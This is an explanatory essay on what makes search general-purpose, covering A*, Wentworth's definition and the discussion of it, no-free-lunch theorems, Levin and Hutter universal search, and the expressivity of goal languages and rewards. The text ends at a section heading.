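# What makes a search process general-purpose rather than domain-specific

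## What general-purpose search means and the criteria proposed for it

In computer science and artificial intelligence, search means looking through possibilities until one meets a stated requirement. The possibilities may be routes on a map, moves in a game, proofs of a theorem or timetables for a school. Some search programs handle only one kind of problem. Those that handle many kinds are usually called general-purpose. The two are easy to tell apart at the extremes but harder in between, because almost every fast search program relies on some knowledge of its subject for its speed, and a program can look general merely because its author put that knowledge in a part that others can replace.

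*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) divides the search methods of its day into two approaches. The mathematical approach worked on any graph, meaning any network of points and connections, with less concern for how long the search took. The heuristic approach used special knowledge of a subject to save effort. For instance, Gelernter's program for geometry proofs used Euclidean diagrams to guide its search, and Samuel's work on games relied on features of the particular game. Heuristic methods generally did not guarantee a minimum-cost solution. The paper's algorithm, A* (pronounced "A-star"), combines the two approaches, with an identifiable boundary between the general procedure and the special knowledge.

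### A route from Los Angeles to Seattle

Suppose someone wants the shortest road route from Los Angeles to Seattle. A state is a situation the traveller can be in, here a city. An action is a drive along one road to the next city, and its length is measured in miles. The states, the actions and their effects together make up the environment, here the road map. The goal specification is the input that names Seattle, and the goal test checks whether a city is Seattle. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a state that passes the test. This question, with its map, start and goal, is an instance. The problem class is the set of questions on which someone means to judge the solver, such as those for all pairs of cities on the map.

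A* keeps a list of cities it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each city *n* on the list a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the shortest route to *n* found so far, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance from *n* to the goal. This estimate is the heuristic, a rule that steers the search towards promising options. At each step A* takes the city with the smallest f. If that city is the goal, the search ends. Otherwise A* looks up the neighbouring cities, scores them, and replaces a city's old score if it has found a shorter route there.

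A map of five cities can illustrate this. By road, Portland is 175 miles from Seattle, 640 from San Francisco and 1,015 from Los Angeles, according to Frommer's *Getting There*. That leaves 375 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles if the route from Portland to Los Angeles passes through San Francisco. Las Vegas is 270 miles from Los Angeles, 570 from San Francisco, 1,020 from Portland and 1,123 from Seattle, according to *Transportation Infrastructure*, a University of Nevada, Las Vegas page.

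Hart and his co-authors suggest using the airline distance to the goal as h, since no road can be shorter. The airline distance to Seattle is 678 miles from San Francisco (FlightConnections, *Direct flights from San Francisco to Seattle / Tacoma*) and 129 miles from Portland (AirMilesCalc, *All Flights from Portland (PDX)*). Los Angeles is 955 air miles from Seattle and 236 from Las Vegas (AirMilesCalc, *All Flights from Los Angeles (LAX)*), so Las Vegas must be at least 955 − 236 = 719 miles from Seattle, and 719 can serve as its estimate.

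| Step | City explored | Cities on the list afterwards, as g + h = f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Los Angeles | Las Vegas 270 + 719 = 989; San Francisco 375 + 678 = 1,053 |
| 2 | Las Vegas | San Francisco 1,053; Seattle 1,393 + 0 = 1,393; Portland 1,290 + 129 = 1,419 |
| 3 | San Francisco | Portland 1,015 + 129 = 1,144; Seattle 1,393 |
| 4 | Portland | Seattle 1,190 + 0 = 1,190 |
| 5 | Seattle | The search ends: San Francisco, Portland, Seattle, 1,190 miles |

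Seattle is already on the list after the second step, at 1,393 miles by way of Las Vegas. A* continues because San Francisco's score of 1,053 leaves room for a shorter route, and one exists. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* always returns a shortest path if h never overestimates the remaining distance and every connection has at least some fixed positive length. If A* were about to stop on a longer route, some unexplored city on the shortest route would still be on the list with a score no greater than that route's length, so A* would have taken that city first.

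The theorem holds even with h = 0 everywhere, so the heuristic serves only to save work. Suppose the map also includes Cheyenne, Wyoming. UNLV lists it as 874 miles from Las Vegas, which makes it 1,144 miles from Los Angeles via Las Vegas. With h = 0, A* explores Cheyenne before it settles on Seattle at 1,190 miles. Any estimate above 46 miles for the trip from Cheyenne to Seattle would prevent this, and the true distance is many hundreds of miles.

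The same program can also find a route from Seattle to Las Vegas. The procedure and the map stay the same, but the start and the goal change, and h now measures the airline distance to Las Vegas, which raises Portland's value from 129 to 763. A* returns the direct road of 1,123 miles rather than the 1,195-mile route through Portland.

A solver for a single maze, by contrast, can be a table that lists the turn to take at each junction. Inside its maze, the table is faster than A* because it needs only one look-up per junction and makes no comparisons. But it stores only the result of an earlier search, so if the exit moves, the table still leads to the old one. Both programs produce a correct route for the original maze and exit, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them there. The difference is that a user can also give A* other mazes and exits.

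### Wentworth's definition

John Wentworth based his definition on that difference. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, posted on the forum LessWrong as johnswentworth (2022), he described a general-purpose search process as one that takes in a problem or goal specification, from a fairly broad range of possible ones, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He wanted to know whether somebody could replace the goal of a trained AI system. In an earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he had proposed finding the search process inside such a system and pointing it at a goal the developers choose. This requires a process that takes its goal as an input.

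Wentworth's main example is a colleague, Benito, who in a couple of years built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and set moderation policies for a website. Benito did most of these things only once, and did them decently. Wentworth uses "search" to mean only the finding of plans. It excludes the rest of what Benito did, such as gathering information, building and updating a picture of the situation, carrying the plan out and noticing when it needs to change.

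He adds that a general-purpose search process has to handle a broad range of problems, "ideally in some realistic environment", but need not solve every possible problem, or even every problem with a short description. Solving every problem with a short description would be NP-hard, he remarks, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no known method stays fast as the instances grow. Without this limit, nothing would qualify, not even humans. Whoever applies the definition still has to decide what counts as broad.

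Oliver Sourbut, in a comment on Wentworth's post, objected that the definition lets in too much. His example is ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line or plane to data. Given a table of measurements X and outcomes y, the task is to find the coefficients b that make the sum of squared errors ‖y − Xb‖² as small as possible, and when the matrix XᵀX has an inverse the answer is a formula:

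b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The formula gives the best solution for any amount of data, but computing it involves no weighing of alternatives. Sourbut would call the formula a very powerful heuristic and reserve "search" for processes that propose options and then evaluate them. A person who uses the formula may well be searching in his sense, because she notices what sort of problem she has, recalls the formula and judges that it will work. If the problem had too many dimensions for the inversion to be practical, she might have rejected the formula and looked for another method.

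The objection applies to the wording of Wentworth's definition, because its two conditions concern only inputs and outputs. One fix, which Sourbut considers, is to read "fairly broad range" strictly, since least squares accepts endlessly many tables of data but only one goal, the smallest squared error. The other is to add a condition on the internal process: a search process looks through possible solutions, partial solutions or constraints until it can return a solution that meets the goal. General-purpose search is then a search process that also satisfies Wentworth's definition. This second fix excludes both the formula and the maze table, but it requires knowing how a solver works before classifying it, and for a neural network that is often uncertain. *Searching for Search*, an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of an image classifier, which narrows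 a huge set of possible pictures down to one label, layer by layer. The narrowing alone resembles search, but few people would call the process search.

Alex Turner objected to the name instead. He suggested "general-purpose planning", because the process takes in a goal and produces a plan, and because "search" suggested to him particular textbook algorithms such as A*. He then partly withdrew the proposal, since "planning" is also the name of a subfield of AI and has its own associations. Wentworth replied that he wanted people to think of those algorithms, because they don't work the way most people imagine search works. Turner was still confused about what the post was arguing. The choice of word matters little, but Wentworth's reply leads to the part of the post that helps distinguish general solvers from special ones.

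### Search without whole candidates

Many of the people Wentworth had discussed the idea with pictured search as "babble and prune", LessWrong writers' term for repeatedly generating complete candidate solutions and throwing out the bad ones. Based on this picture, a commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argued that trained systems would not rely much on search, since a model limited to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans.

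Wentworth answers that even A* doesn't list whole routes and compare them. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it finds the best way to San Francisco, then to Portland, and builds the full route from those pieces. On a street grid ten blocks by ten, 184,756 different shortest routes connect opposite corners, but there are only 121 crossings, and it is enough to find the best way to each one.

Wentworth says that people planning a trip to the grocery store depart further from the babble-and-prune picture. They can choose a shop later because shops are everywhere, but they look for a free slot first because their calendar is tight. Frozen food has to go home at once, so the slot should be near the end of the day. Each consideration rules out many plans without spelling any of them out. Wentworth acknowledges that some babbling also happens, but thinks it contributes little. When Leon Lang asked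 in the comments whether finding a solution to each constraint itself requires babbling, Wentworth answered that babbling is fine on a small subproblem but fails when solutions fill only a tiny fraction of a large space. He said most of the algorithmic effort goes into breaking the large problem into small ones.

The commenter under the earlier post made a second point, which this reply doesn't answer. If a system weighs ten plans and picks the best, most of the search happened when those ten were generated. A solver might then accept any goal when choosing among plans but still generate only plans suited to one goal. So finding a part of the solver that takes a goal as input isn't enough to show that the solver is general-purpose.

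### The criteria

Six properties might separate general-purpose from domain-specific search. Five appear in Wentworth's post, the replies to it or *Searching for Search*. The sixth, extra computation on hard instances, is based on A*, which explores more cities when the best route is harder to find.

- The solver accepts a wide range of goals and is retargetable, meaning that a user can have it pursue a different goal by changing the goal specification alone.
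- It produces its own heuristics for a new problem, for example by relaxation, which means dropping some of the constraints and using the solution of the easier problem as a guide.
- It breaks a problem into subgoals and runs the same search on each of them.
- It spends more computation on hard instances than on easy ones.
- One method serves problems that have nothing to do with one another, which Wentworth expects training to favour because a few general pieces take up less room in a network than many special ones.
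- It succeeds on goals and in environments that neither its designers nor its training prepared it for, an ability that Thane Ruthenis, in a comment on the same post, thinks the real world selects for directly.

A solver can meet some of these criteria but not others. A*, as Hart, Nilsson and Raphael described it, takes any start and goal on any suitable graph, but a person has to supply the heuristic function h.

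The first property is ambiguous in a way that also affects all the others. A solver's accepted range is the set of goals that a user can state in its input language. Its solved range is the set of goals that it achieves within a stated budget of time and memory. Consider a program that writes out every string of letters in turn and checks each one against a test the user supplies. Its accepted range is enormous, since it includes any goal that a string of letters can meet and a program can check. At a billion checks a second, it needs about 39 hours to check all ten-letter strings and about three years to check all twelve-letter strings. With a budget of one day, its solved range contains little beyond goals with very short answers. The maze table, by contrast, accepts only one goal and always achieves it.

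Wentworth's definition uses both ranges. The goals given as input belong to the accepted range, and the requirement that the plan solve the problem concerns the solved range. His proviso loosens that requirement without setting a budget. People who disagree about whether a solver is general may have different ranges or budgets in mind.

The chess program Stockfish combines a search through possible moves with heuristics that estimate whether a move is likely to win. The search can work with a wider range of goals than the heuristics can. A commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* imagined giving Stockfish another goal, to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has on the board. The search could use that goal unchanged, but the estimates of winning chances would no longer speed it up, and someone would probably have to recompute the whole table of solved endgames.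 The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for pawns would take an entirely parallel learning process.

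## Why no search process is best on every problem

Stockfish's heuristics help with one goal but not with another. More generally, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so an algorithm that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

Levin's 1973 paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* stated that for a large family of problems there is a procedure whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term. This older result is compatible with the one above, because the two measure effort differently and assume the solver has different information.

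### The theorem and its assumptions

Wolpert and Macready start with a finite set X of candidate solutions and a finite set Y of values. A problem is a function f that gives each candidate a value, such as the cost of a timetable. There are |Y|^|X| such functions, where |X| is the number of candidates and |Y| is the number of values. An algorithm can get information about f only by querying one candidate at a time, and each query returns that candidate's value. It chooses the next query based on the earlier candidates and their values.

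The theorem depends on three assumptions. The sets are finite, which is true of anything on a digital computer. The algorithm never queries the same candidate twice. Its performance after *m* queries depends only on the *m* values returned, for instance on the lowest of them. The theorem therefore ignores computing time. As Igel points out in the review *No Free Lunch Theorems*, an algorithm that goes through the candidates in a fixed order counts as equal to one that runs a complex simulation before each query.

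The function is also a black box, so the algorithm gets only the values of whole candidates. Wolpert and Macready therefore exclude branch and bound, which scores partial solutions to rule out many candidates at once. A* scores partial routes, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it either.

Let v be any sequence of *m* values. Then for any two algorithms a and b

Σ_f P(v | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(v | f, m, b)

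where P(v | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a gets the values v from its first *m* queries on f, and the sum runs over all functions. If the algorithms make no random choices, each probability is 0 or 1, and each side just counts the functions on which the algorithm gets v. The two counts agree for every v, so the average performance agrees too, whichever measure somebody prefers.

A small case with four points, each with the value 0 or 1, shows why. There are 16 possible functions, and whichever point an algorithm queries first, the value is 0 for eight of them and 1 for the other eight. After either answer, the eight functions that remain contain every combination of values for the other three points, so whichever of those points comes next, four functions return 0 and four return 1. Each of the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 therefore comes up for exactly four functions, even if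 the algorithm uses the first answer to choose its second query. Wolpert and Macready's proof repeats this step for any number of queries.

Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* gives a shorter argument. It supposes that an opponent inside the black box invents the function during the search, drawing a random value each time the algorithm queries a new point. This makes all functions equally likely. The draws don't depend on which point the algorithm picked, so no way of picking points can be better than another. Culberson compares such a search to a film scene in which a blind man twists a Rubik's cube and asks his friend after each twist whether he has solved it.

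Averaged over all functions, an algorithm that climbs towards higher values finds a maximum no faster than one that moves towards lower values. An algorithm that beats random search on some set of functions must do worse than random search, on average, on the rest.

### One target among four points

Now suppose exactly one of the four points, the target, has the value 1 and the others have the value 0. Every query before the one that hits the target returns 0, so an algorithm gets no feedback that could change its plans and might as well fix its order in advance. The table shows the number of queries up to and including the one that hits the target.

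| Target | Order A, B, C, D | Order D, C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 |
| Average over all four | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average over A and B only | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Any other order also finds one of the targets on the first query, one on the second, one on the third and one on the fourth, so its average is 2.5 as well. Igel gives the general formula for the average number of queries when n of the points are targets:

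(|X| + 1) / (n + 1)

Here the formula gives (4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 2.5. In the order the search visits the points, the n targets divide the other |X| − n points into n + 1 stretches, including one before the first target and one after the last. By symmetry, all stretches have the same average length, (|X| − n)/(n + 1). The search has to get through the first stretch and then make one more query to reach a target, so the average number of queries is (|X| − n)/(n + 1) + 1 = (|X| + 1)/(n + 1). With a million points and a single target, the search takes about 500,000 queries on average.

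If someone knows that the target is at A or B, searching in the order A, B, C, D takes 1.5 queries on average, and the reverse order takes 3.5. But the first order takes 3.5 queries on average when the target is at C or D, so it is no better than the reverse order across all four locations.

It isn't enough that the problems have some structure. Suppose the target always lies within one particular pair of points, but nobody knows which pair. There are six possible pairs, and averaged over them every order needs 2.5 queries again. Wolpert and Macready make the same point in general terms: structure is a reason to prefer an algorithm only if somebody knows what the structure is and builds it into the algorithm. They express this as a sum over functions,

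P(v | m, a) = Σ_f P(v | f, m, a) P(f)

where P(f) is the probability that f is the problem at hand. An algorithm does well if it gets good values on the functions that have high probability. Decades of work on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, have produced algorithms that fit the instances those researchers care about.

Avoiding repeated queries can improve a search without any knowledge of the problem. An algorithm that picks one of the four points at random each time, with repeats allowed, needs four queries on average to hit a single target, compared with 2.5 if it never repeats. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) proves a result of this kind for any distribution over any set of problems. If algorithms are judged by the set of distinct values they find, on a measure that never falls when the set grows, a randomly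 chosen search without repeats can be expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen search with repeats.

### Which sets of problems make all searches equal

Nobody needs a solver for all possible functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all algorithms have the same average performance on a set of functions, on every measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation (reviewed by Igel). A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any of its functions' values among the points always gives a function that is also in the set. The set of the four single-target functions is closed, but the set of functions with the target at A or B isn't, because a shuffle can move the target to C.

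Closed sets are rare. A shuffle changes where the 1s are but not how many there are, so the 16 functions on four points fall into five groups:

- 1 function without any 1s
- 4 functions with one
- 6 functions with two
- 4 functions with three
- 1 function with four

A closed set that contains one function from a group must contain the whole group. Each of the five groups is therefore either entirely in a closed set or entirely out of it, which gives 2⁵ = 32 closed sets, or 31 without the empty one. There are 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets of functions, so about one in 2,100 is closed. With eight points instead of four, the fraction is about 10⁻⁷⁴. Igel and Toussaint (2003) proved the general counting formula in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*.

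This count alone proves little about practice, since nobody draws practical problems at random from all sets of functions, and the closed sets might be the important ones. Igel and Toussaint therefore add that in most real problems some candidates are neighbours, and values can't change arbitrarily between neighbours. If no function in a set has its best value right next to its worst, the set isn't closed, because some shuffle of the values would put the two side by side. Similarly, on a road map, a route with a detour is longer than the same route without it. Shuffling the lengths among the routes would make some routes shorter with a detour than without it, which is impossible on a real map.

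Problem classes also differ in how likely each function is. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, proved that all algorithms perform equally well on average exactly when any two functions that take each value the same number of times are equally likely. Suppose the single target is at A with probability 0.4, at B with 0.3, at C with 0.2 and at D with 0.1. Searching in the order A, B, C, D takes 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2 queries on average, and the reverse order takes 3. Likewise, universal intelligence, a score that averages an agent's results over all computable environments, can give agents different scores because it weights the environments unequally.

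Even when a set isn't closed, there may be little to gain from choosing one algorithm over another. Marshall and Hinton stress that the guarantee is only that at least one performance measure separates at least one pair of algorithms. If the target is at A or B, the search orders A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D still tie at an average of 1.5 queries. The measure that Igel and Toussaint use in their proof is also artificial, since it gives an algorithm 1 point for producing one particular complete sequence of values and 0 for anything else.

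Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved that an algorithm that does well on one function does badly on many others that are almost identical to it, a result Igel presents as the Almost No Free Lunch theorem. For example, an algorithm might do well on f, a function on strings of 30 bits. There are just over a billion such strings, which can be divided into about a million blocks of 1,024. With 1,024 queries the algorithm can visit at most 1,024 blocks, so there must be a block that it visits with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. If one string in that block is given a better value than any in f, the new function agrees with f on all but at most 1,024 of the billion strings, but the algorithm has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding its optimum within 1,024 queries. An enormous number of such functions exist, and many are hardly more complicated than f.

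Good results on one test function don't guarantee good results on functions that look almost the same. How much this matters depends on whether functions with a hidden optimum occur in practice. Igel doubts that some of the deceptive functions used as benchmarks are likely to, and would even consider it an advantage for an algorithm to do worse on such functions and better elsewhere.

### Levin's universal search

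Levin's result concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check. In Levin's definition, a search problem has the form "given x, find some y" such that a property A(x, y) holds. The length of y and the time needed to check the property must both be comparable to the length of x. Two quantities are comparable if each is at most a fixed power of the other, apart from small constants. For example, x could be a large number and y a pair of smaller numbers whose product is x. Finding the pair may be hard, but checking it takes one multiplication.

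Levin stated that each such problem has an algorithm with optimal running time, up to a constant factor and an added term comparable to the length of x. He didn't describe the algorithm. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, thinks this may be one reason the theorem got little attention. Another is that the same short paper contained Levin's discovery of the problems now called NP-complete, to which all other problems of this family reduce. Trakhtenbrot's colleagues in Novosibirsk never saw Levin's algorithm, and one of them, Sazonov, published his own in 1980.

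*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the usual version, which runs all possible programs in parallel on the input x. A program p of length l(p) bits gets 2^−l(p) of the computing time. The programs are written in a code where no program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1. For instance, the programs 0, 10 and 110 get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of the time. Whenever a program halts, the procedure checks whether its output y is a solution, and it stops at the first one that is. The check is necessary because an arbitrary program can output anything.

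Suppose that some program p solves the instance in t steps, including the check of its answer. After T steps in total, p has received 2^−l(p) × T of them. It has finished once this reaches t, which happens at

T = 2^l(p) × t

The universal search takes at most 2^l(p) times as long as p, and it may stop sooner if another program finds a solution first. This bound holds for every program p, so nobody has to know in advance which one is good. The factor depends on the program but not on the instance. If the best program's running time grows with the square of the input length, the universal search's grows no faster than that, apart from the time spent switching between programs.

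The factor is nevertheless enormous. For a program of 100 bits, the length of about twelve typed characters, it is

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰

If this program takes one second to solve an instance, the bound on the universal search's running time is about 4 × 10²² years. A computer that does a billion steps a second can do 8.64 × 10¹³ steps in one day. For programs that solve an instance in 1,000 steps, the bound then covers lengths of up to 36 bits. Running the search for a thousand days would add only about ten bits.

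The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can bring domain knowledge back in. If one short command in the language runs A*, the universal search finds routes quickly, but all programs that don't start with that command have to share the remaining time. Choosing a language plays the same role as choosing an order among the four points.

Levin's result doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. A program in Levin's search can read the problem instance x, and the rules of the problem are fixed, whereas a black-box algorithm can read only the values of the candidates it queries. Levin also compares universal search with other programs on each instance instead of averaging over all functions. If no program solves a problem much faster than trying all candidates, universal search is just as slow but still counts as optimal. With only four points to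 search, the constant factor makes Levin's bound useless, because no sensible search needs more than four queries.

Trakhtenbrot notes that the guarantee covers only inputs for which a solution exists. The survey *On Optimal Inverters* states explicitly that the search runs forever on the others. The search's running time also includes every check, so a slow check makes it useless. Even so, Hutter cites cases in which researchers successfully applied Levin search, "when handled with care", to difficult problems in machine learning.

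### Hutter's variant

Hutter wanted to remove Levin search's huge factor and its need for a quick check. One of his examples is multiplying two n × n matrices. The only obvious way to check a product is to compute it again, so Levin search doesn't help. The school method takes about 2n³ steps. Strassen's method takes about c × n^2.81, but the constant c is so large that the school method is faster for all sizes that occur in practice. Nobody knew whether any method takes only about n² log n steps.

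Hutter's algorithm M starts with any correct program, or just with a formal specification of the problem, and divides the computing time among three activities:

- 10% goes into listing all proofs in a formal system of logic, in order of length. Whenever a proof shows that some program p solves the problem and that t_p(x) is an upper limit on its running time for input x, M adds p and t_p to a list.
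- 10% goes into computing these time limits for the current input, with shares set by length as in Levin search.
- 80% goes into running the program with the lowest time limit so far, for 1 step, then from the start again for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until it finishes.

He proved that for every program p with such a proof

time_M(x) ≤ 5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time_t(x) + c_p

where time_t(x) is the time needed to compute the limit t_p(x), and d_p and c_p are constants that don't depend on x. The 5 comes from the restarts. Suppose M has already found p, with time limit t. The run that finishes has length k, where k is more than t but at most 2t. The earlier runs, of length k/2, k/4 and so on, add up to less than k, so all runs together take less than 2k, which is at most 4t. These runs get only 80% of the time, and 4t/0.8 = 5t. If there is a program that provably multiplies tables in about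 n² log n steps, M takes at most about five times as long on large tables, although nobody has ever seen that program.

The extra computation is now in the constants. Hutter's bound for c_p contains the factor 40 × 2^(L+1), where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits this is about 10³⁰³ steps. M can remember the proofs it has found, so it needs to run these steps only once, but no computer could run that many. Hutter calls the constants tremendous and hopes that better theorem provers could shrink them.

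Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program there is another that is much faster on nearly all inputs. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty only because it ignores programs that can't be proved correct. It also requires a formal specification. Hutter writes that his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, and Benito's task of setting moderation policies for a website is one of these.

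### A problem class and a budget

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no solver is better than the others on average over all possible problems, so "general-purpose" can't mean that. A claim that a solver is general has to specify the class of problems and, if some are more common than others, how likely each one is. A solver can still be useful far beyond one domain. Igel thinks broad methods are often a good choice when people know only a few general properties of their problems, or when tuning a method to each problem would take too long.

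A claim that a search process is general-purpose should specify limits on time and memory as well as the class of problems covered. Levin's search covers every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and Hutter's covers every problem that someone can specify formally, yet neither would find a route to Seattle in a reasonable time unless its designer had built in a language suited to routes. A testable claim would be that a solver finds a shortest route between any two cities on any road map with a million junctions, within a second and a gigabyte of memory. If those limits were a thousand times larger, a solver with a worse heuristic might pass the same test.

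## How wide a range of goals the solver can be given

The range of goals a solver accepts depends on its goal language, the rules for what a goal specification may contain. A route finder for a road map with a million junctions accepts a million different goals, but they all have the form "be at junction X". A user can't ask it to collect a parcel on the way or to avoid Las Vegas. One goal language is more expressive than another if it can be used to state all the same goals and some others. A solver that uses the more expressive language accepts a wider range of goals.

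### Five goal languages for one delivery van

Suppose a delivery van drives between Los Angeles, San Francisco, Las Vegas, Portland and Seattle on the same roads as before. A state records which city the van is in and where each parcel is, either in the van or in one of the cities. The actions are driving along a road, loading a parcel and unloading a parcel. From here on, only the goal language changes.

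The simplest language names a target location, such as "the van is in Seattle".

A conjunction is a list of facts that must all hold at the end, such as "the van is in Portland and parcel 1 is in Seattle". A target location can't express this goal, because it doesn't mention parcels.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes whole histories, which are sequences of states and actions from the start. It adds words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so it can express goals like "the van stays out of Las Vegas until parcel 1 is in Seattle". A conjunction can't express this goal because it applies only to the final state, and a van that went through Las Vegas too early can end up in the same state as one that didn't.

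A user could get around this by adding a fact called "broke the rule" to the state and rewriting the driving actions so that the fact becomes true if the van enters Las Vegas while parcel 1 is not in Seattle. The goal can then be written as a list of facts again. But the user has changed the environment as well as the goal specification, and a solver is retargetable only if changing the goal specification is enough.

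A reward function can score histories on a scale, whereas a formula is only true or false of each one. The van has three sensible routes from Los Angeles to Seattle: 1,190 miles through San Francisco and Portland, 1,393 miles through Las Vegas, and 1,465 miles through Las Vegas and Portland. Any formula is either true of at least two of these routes or false of at least two, so it cannot rank all three from best to worst. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) states a general version of this limit for policies, which are rules that pick an action in each state, possibly at random. If neither the environment nor the policies involve chance, no LTL formula can rank three policies from best to worst.

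A reward function R gives a number for each action, and the total for a history is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward for the first action, R₁ for the second and so on, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is minus the number of miles driven and γ is 0.99, the three routes get about −1,180, −1,382 and −1,451, which puts them in the right order.

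Reward functions of this kind are called Markov, because each reward depends only on the latest step: the state, the action and the state that follows. For this reason they lose some of what formulas can do. Suppose the van has to take a parcel to Portland and come back to Los Angeles by the same road, either through San Francisco both times or through Las Vegas both times. Let a and b be the total rewards for the outward trip through San Francisco and Las Vegas, and c and d the rewards for the return trip through San Francisco and Las Vegas. Each outward trip takes two drives, so the discount on the return trip is the same either way. The goal requires

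- a + c > a + d, so that a van that went out through San Francisco also returns that way
- b + d > b + c, so that a van that went out through Las Vegas also returns that way

The first line implies c > d and the second implies d > c, so no reward function will do.

The road map example is adapted from one with two states and two actions in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The paper's other example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable, and no Markov reward makes these four better than all the rest. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that this is because any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, so is going left in some squares and up in others. By the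 same argument, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

To estimate how common such goals are, Abel and his co-authors built small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, reward functions could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies in a set became less alike. The researchers caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function, or reports that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the environment.

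Abel and colleagues also prove that some tasks can be captured by a reward function in each of several environments, but not by the same reward function in all of them. Writing a reward function may therefore require knowing the environment, even when the goal, such as "be in Seattle", can be stated without knowing the map.

The last language accepts any program that takes a history and returns a score. Such a program can check a formula, add up rewards or compare the outward road with the return road, so for histories of limited length the language covers both LTL and Markov rewards.

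### When one language can replace another

Adding the fact "broke the rule" turned a goal about histories into a list of facts. If such translations always add little to the problem, the richer language is only more convenient. Nebel (2000), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, worked out what could count as "little". He compared planning languages that differ mostly in how they describe actions, but the same standard could apply to goals.

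STRIPS is the simplest in a family of planning languages. Each STRIPS action has a list of preconditions, which are facts that must hold beforehand, and a list of facts that it makes true or false. Richer languages in the family allow incomplete knowledge of the state, any logical formula as a precondition, or conditional effects, which occur only if some condition holds when the action takes place.

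In Nebel's account, one language is at least as expressive as another if a compilation scheme can translate the other language into it. A compilation scheme has to meet these conditions:

- A plan exists for the translated problem exactly when one exists for the original.
- The translated list of facts and actions is at most polynomially longer, meaning that its length stays below some fixed power of the original length.
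- The scheme translates the actions without knowing the particular start and goal, and it translates the start and goal fact by fact, with a fast procedure.

The translation of the actions may take any amount of time, because Nebel wants to know what a language can express concisely, not how quickly someone can find the expression. Without the last condition, the translator could solve the problem itself and write down a trivial problem with the same answer, which would make all languages look equally expressive.

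Nebel also measures how much longer the plans become. A scheme preserves plan length exactly if it adds at most a constant number of steps, linearly if the new length is at most a constant multiple of the old length plus a constant, and polynomially if the new length is at most a polynomial in the length of the old plan and the size of the problem.

His main example is an action that copies n facts. In the van's case, suppose there are n parcels and a delivery sheet with one box for each. The action "scan" ticks the boxes of all parcels aboard and clears the others. With conditional effects, scan can be written as a single action, so a one-step plan produces a correct sheet.

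Without conditional effects, an action changes the same facts whatever the situation. Writing a separate scan action for every possible load would take over a trillion actions for 40 parcels. Nebel proved that no compilation scheme can avoid this problem if plan length may grow only linearly. Under that limit, a one-step plan becomes a plan with at most some fixed number of steps, however many parcels there are. Suppose the translation for 40 parcels has 1,600 actions and allows three steps. There are then about 4.1 billion possible plans for about 1.1 trillion possible loads, so at least two loads must share a plan. That plan makes the same changes to the sheet for both loads, so the sheet will be wrong for at least one of them. Allowing more actions or more steps doesn't help in the long run, because 2ⁿ eventually overtakes any fixed power of n.

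Conditional effects can be replaced with ordinary actions if plans may grow polynomially. For example, a single scan that updates a box for every parcel can be replaced with two actions per parcel, one that ticks the box if the parcel is aboard and one that clears it if the parcel isn't. A few extra facts force the planner to finish all the boxes before it does anything else. With 40 parcels, the planner has 80 such actions available, and the scan takes 40 steps instead of one. So whether conditional effects add expressive power depends on how much longer plans may get.

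The complexity of deciding whether a plan exists is too crude a measure to show this difference. The problem is PSPACE-complete for every language in Nebel's family, from plain STRIPS to the richest, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

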